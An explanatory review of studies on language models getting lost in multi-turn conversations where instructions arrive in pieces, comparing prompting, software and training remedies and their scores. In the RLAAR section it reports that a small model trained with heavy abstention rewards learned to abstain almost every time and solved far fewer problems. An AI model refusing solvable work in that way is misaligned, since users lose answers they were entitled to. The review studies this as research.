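Because repetition recovered only part of the loss and a lower temperature did little, Laban and colleagues conclude that language models should handle multi-turn conversation without outside software to restate it for them. They say model builders have put a lot of effort into aptitude, and they urge those builders to prioritize reliability.

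### Three targets for model builders

By their definition, a reliable model meets three targets:

1. Its aptitude is similar in single-turn and multi-turn conversations.
2. Its unreliability (U) is below 15 in multi-turn conversations.
3. It achieves both at the default temperature, T = 1.

Laban and colleagues don't say how close aptitude has to be to count as "similar". It fell by about 16% in SHARDED, so their 15 models were not very far from the first target. They were much further from the second, an unreliability below 15. The most reliable model in SHARDED, Cohere's Command-A, had an unreliability of 44. Even in FULL, only four models scored below 15 (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3-70B and Llama 4 Scout). To meet the second target, a model would therefore have to be about as reliable over several messages as the best models were with one.

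A model can also meet the second target by failing consistently. In *SeDT*, Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini five times on each instruction in the Actions task. Its unreliability in SHARDED was 14.5, just below the limit, but its average score was only 46.7.

### Advice to users

Laban and colleagues also advise users to start a new conversation and give the same information again, if they have time, and to put everything in one message before retrying. A user can ask the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and paste the reply into a new conversation. This turns a SHARDED conversation into something like CONCAT. Some users of Cursor, a programming tool, already recommend starting new conversations often.

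The researchers call this advice "cumbersome" and say it offers only "patched solutions". The user has to notice that the model is lost, stop, and copy the text over by hand, and the next long conversation can go wrong in the same way. Laban and colleagues expect users to need such advice less as models improve, so they leave the lasting fix to model builders.

The evidence for consolidating comes from CONCAT, which listed only the original shards. The researchers did not test summaries written by a model that was already lost. If a model has assumed that Jay wants 100 snowballs, it may copy that number into the summary, so users should check the summary before pasting it. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test in which plain summaries raised GPT-4o-mini's average score only from 53.6 to 54.7.

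### Could better software be enough?

These remedies fell short, but that is weak evidence that the model itself must change. Laban and colleagues tried two simple kinds of repetition on two models, and both left the model's old replies in the conversation. Researchers have since reported larger gains from software that rewrites or resets the history, such as ERGO. Laban later co-wrote a paper on a method of this kind, so he doesn't seem to have ruled out fixing the problem with software.

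Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, tested how much a model's old replies matter. They took finished SHARDED conversations, deleted all the model's earlier replies and had the same untrained model answer the last message again:

| Task | Earlier replies kept | Earlier replies deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 16.8 | 54.5 |
| Database | 38.2 | 43.2 |
| Math | 60.2 | 78.0 |
| Code | 74.4 | 79.9 |

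The average rose from 47.4 to 63.9 with no change to the model.

Deleting replies does not always help this much. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" in 2,973 conversations. Across five models and six tasks, scores rose by an average of only 2.7 points out of 100. The researchers then took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved the result. Each conversation had about six replies to try, so some of these improvements may be luck. Still, the result suggests that good software would need to identify which replies cause harm.

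SeDT keeps the conversation history and adds labels to it. Before the last answer, the software scores each of the user's messages for relevance to the task and marks it "confirmed" or "uncertain". Average scores on three tasks rose by 10 to 18 points, depending on the model. Unreliability fell in seven of nine combinations of model and task, but no combination that started above 15 fell below it. Like RECAP, SeDT acts on the last message, so it has the same practical problem.

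Other results support Laban and his co-authors' case for fixing the model. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, tried four ways to stop five small models from answering too early. Two were instructions in the prompt, and two used a separate check on whether the user had given enough information. Scores rose in only five of the 20 combinations of model and method. When Llama-3.1-8B did its own check, its score fell from 44.7 to 4.4.

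There is also a case for improving the model even if software fixes work. Every product would need its own software, which adds cost and delay, and deleting old replies can destroy work the user still needs. A model that handles the conversation well avoids both problems.

### Training models on sharded conversations

Three research groups have tried to fix the problem through training. The earliest method, RLAAR, uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models hold whole sharded conversations about school arithmetic and programming. In most conversations, the model eventually received every shard and earned a reward for a correct final answer. In about a tenth, the researchers withheld some shards, and the model earned the reward only by writing "Abstain".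 Training started with complete instructions, then moved to two shards and gradually up to five.

The balance between the two rewards matters. When the researchers held shards back in half the conversations, their smallest model learned to abstain almost every time and solved far fewer problems.

According to the summary of the RLAAR paper, the SHARDED score of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 62.6% to 75.1% of its CONCAT score. Its SHARDED accuracy itself, averaged over four tasks, rose from 50.6 to 60.6. The model also recognized that it lacked information in 73% of incomplete conversations, up from 34%.

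Found in Conversation trains a model to imitate its own single-turn behaviour. In the first stage, the model learns from example conversations to hold off or ask for a missing detail until it has everything. In the second, the researchers run two copies of the model on the same problem. The "teacher" gets all the shards in one message, as in CONCAT. The "student" gets them one at a time and has its own earlier replies in the conversation. Training then moves the student's probabilities for each token of the final answer closer to the teacher's by reducing

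$$L = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t \in Y} D_{\text{JS}}\left(p_t^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_t^{\text{student}}\right),$$

where $Y$ is the set of token positions in the answer. $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the first stage raised SHARDED accuracy on Math from 44.7 to 55.6, and the second raised it to 71.7, which matches the untrained model's 71.5 in CONCAT. The four other models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, recovered 75% to 100% of their losses, but the training also lowered the smallest model's CONCAT score by 7.6 points. After a little more training on Database and Actions, all five models also improved on those tasks.

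MAIGO also uses the model as its own teacher, but it trains the replies in the middle of the conversation as well as the final answer. For the middle replies, the teacher gets the same user messages as the student, but without any of the earlier replies. For the final answer, the teacher also gets the complete instruction. The student therefore learns to reply as if its earlier mistakes weren't there. Qwen2.5-7B's average SHARDED score rose from 52.8 to 66.1, while its FULL score barely changed.

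This table compares the three methods on some of the models. The single-message scores come from before training and are CONCAT for the first two methods and FULL for MAIGO:

| Method and model | Tasks | SHARDED before | SHARDED after | Single message | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAAR, Qwen3-8B | four | 50.6 | 60.6 | 80.9 | 33% |
| RLAAR, Qwen2.5-7B | four | 41.1 | 58.8 | 76.6 | 50% |
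| Found in Conversation, Llama-3.1-8B | Math | 44.7 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 100% |
| Found in Conversation, Phi-4 | Math | 61.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 75% |
| MAIGO, Qwen2.5-7B | four | 52.8 | 66.1 | 79.3 | 50% |
| MAIGO, Llama-3.1-8B | four | 50.7 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 75% |

The studies used different test questions and simulated users, so small differences between the methods mean little.

None of the three studies shows that a model meets Laban's targets, because they all report average scores rather than aptitude or unreliability (U). Found in Conversation comes closest. Its tests ran at T = 1, as the third target requires, and its two Llama models did as well on average in SHARDED as they had in CONCAT. But models with the same average can differ in U. Chen and colleagues ran every instruction ten times, so they could calculate U from their existing results.

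RLAAR and MAIGO still leave large gaps in average scores. After MAIGO training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.8 on Actions in SHARDED and 82.1 in FULL.

All three groups trained small models on conversations made in much the same way as the test conversations, so the gains may be smaller with real users. Chen and colleagues did one small check with a less cooperative user, who gave false numbers and corrected them later. On the same 20 problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.5 with this user and 71.0 with the usual simulated user.

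In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, a fourth group (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to keep a short, regularly updated memory in place of the growing conversation. Training on sharded school arithmetic also improved the models' results on harder mathematics.

### The intent-mismatch objection

Liu and colleagues disagree with Laban about the cause. They think an early guess is a reasonable response to training that rewards helpful answers and often penalizes evasive ones. In their view, the model can still do the task but misreads what the user wants. They split the chance of a response $R$, given the conversation $C$, into two parts:

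$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

Here $I$ is what the user might intend, $P(I \mid C)$ describes how the model infers that intention, and $P(R \mid I)$ describes how it carries out a request once the intention is clear. Liu and colleagues argue that the problem lies in inferring the intention, because users leave out details and the model then assumes they want what an average user would want. They say that larger models or more training alone can't fix this.

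Their remedy is a second language model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the first model answers. To guide it, another model compares failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks and writes down general rules. This took only five examples per task. The results on Code, Database, Actions and Math were:

| Model | FULL | SHARDED | With mediator | Share recovered |
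|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

(The paper prints 92.7 as GPT-5.2's FULL average, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator is a good answer to Laban's claim that outside software isn't enough. For GPT-4o-mini, it recovered a larger share of the loss than RECAP or SNOWBALL did in the original study. But all three models still scored 13 to 18 points below FULL, and they remained unreliable by Laban's standard. With the mediator, Liu and colleagues measured an average gap of 30 to 37 points between the best and worst of five runs. On pass-or-fail tasks, an instruction with mixed results has a gap of 100, and its U, Laban's measure of unreliability, would be 60 or 100 over five runs. U would therefore be at least 60% of the average gap, which is at least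 18 for every model and above Laban's limit of 15.

Their explanation of the cause is less convincing. Details are missing early in a SHARDED conversation, but the user has supplied all of them by the last message. Models do well when they get nearly the same words in one message, so missing information can't explain why they still fail at the end. Training also closed the gap for Llama-3.1-8B on Math without teaching it anything about an individual user, which counts against the claim that training can't close it.

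The mediator's rules suggest another cause, the model's old replies. One rule is to collect the facts the user gave and ignore the model's replies, which would help if those replies were the problem, as Laban, Zheng and their colleagues think. The test also can't show much about differences between users, because the simulated users all behave in much the same way, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

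They have a stronger point about the simulated user, which rarely objects to a wrong guess, so a model may treat its silence as approval. But more objections would change the conversation without making the model better at recovering by itself.

### Has the gap narrowed in newer models?

Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that the problem hadn't been fixed by the end of 2025. GPT-5.2 lost 47% of its FULL score in SHARDED, more than the much older GPT-4o-mini, which lost 38%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, lost 36%. Liu and colleagues revealed the shards in a logical order, which should have made the conversations easier to follow than in the original test.

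Li and colleagues, who tried the "Acknowledged" replacement, included newer models in their tests, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and xAI's Grok 4.5. They found that the size of the drop depended on the model and the task, and that models with better single-message scores were not necessarily better at conversations. Of 2,989 model-instruction pairs, 977 (33%) did clearly worse in SHARDED than in FULL. Every model had at least five such instructions in each of the six tasks.

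That figure leaves out instructions where a model did better in SHARDED, so it isn't an average drop and can't be compared with Laban's 39%. The researchers also ran each model at T = 0 and scored only its last answer, while Laban and colleagues used T = 1 and counted the best attempt.

The problem also appears in ordinary question answering. Handa and Azad found that performance dropped in the SHARDED setting even when their models had no documents to search.

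These studies show that the problem persisted in models from late 2025 and 2026, but none covers the strongest models available in December 2026.
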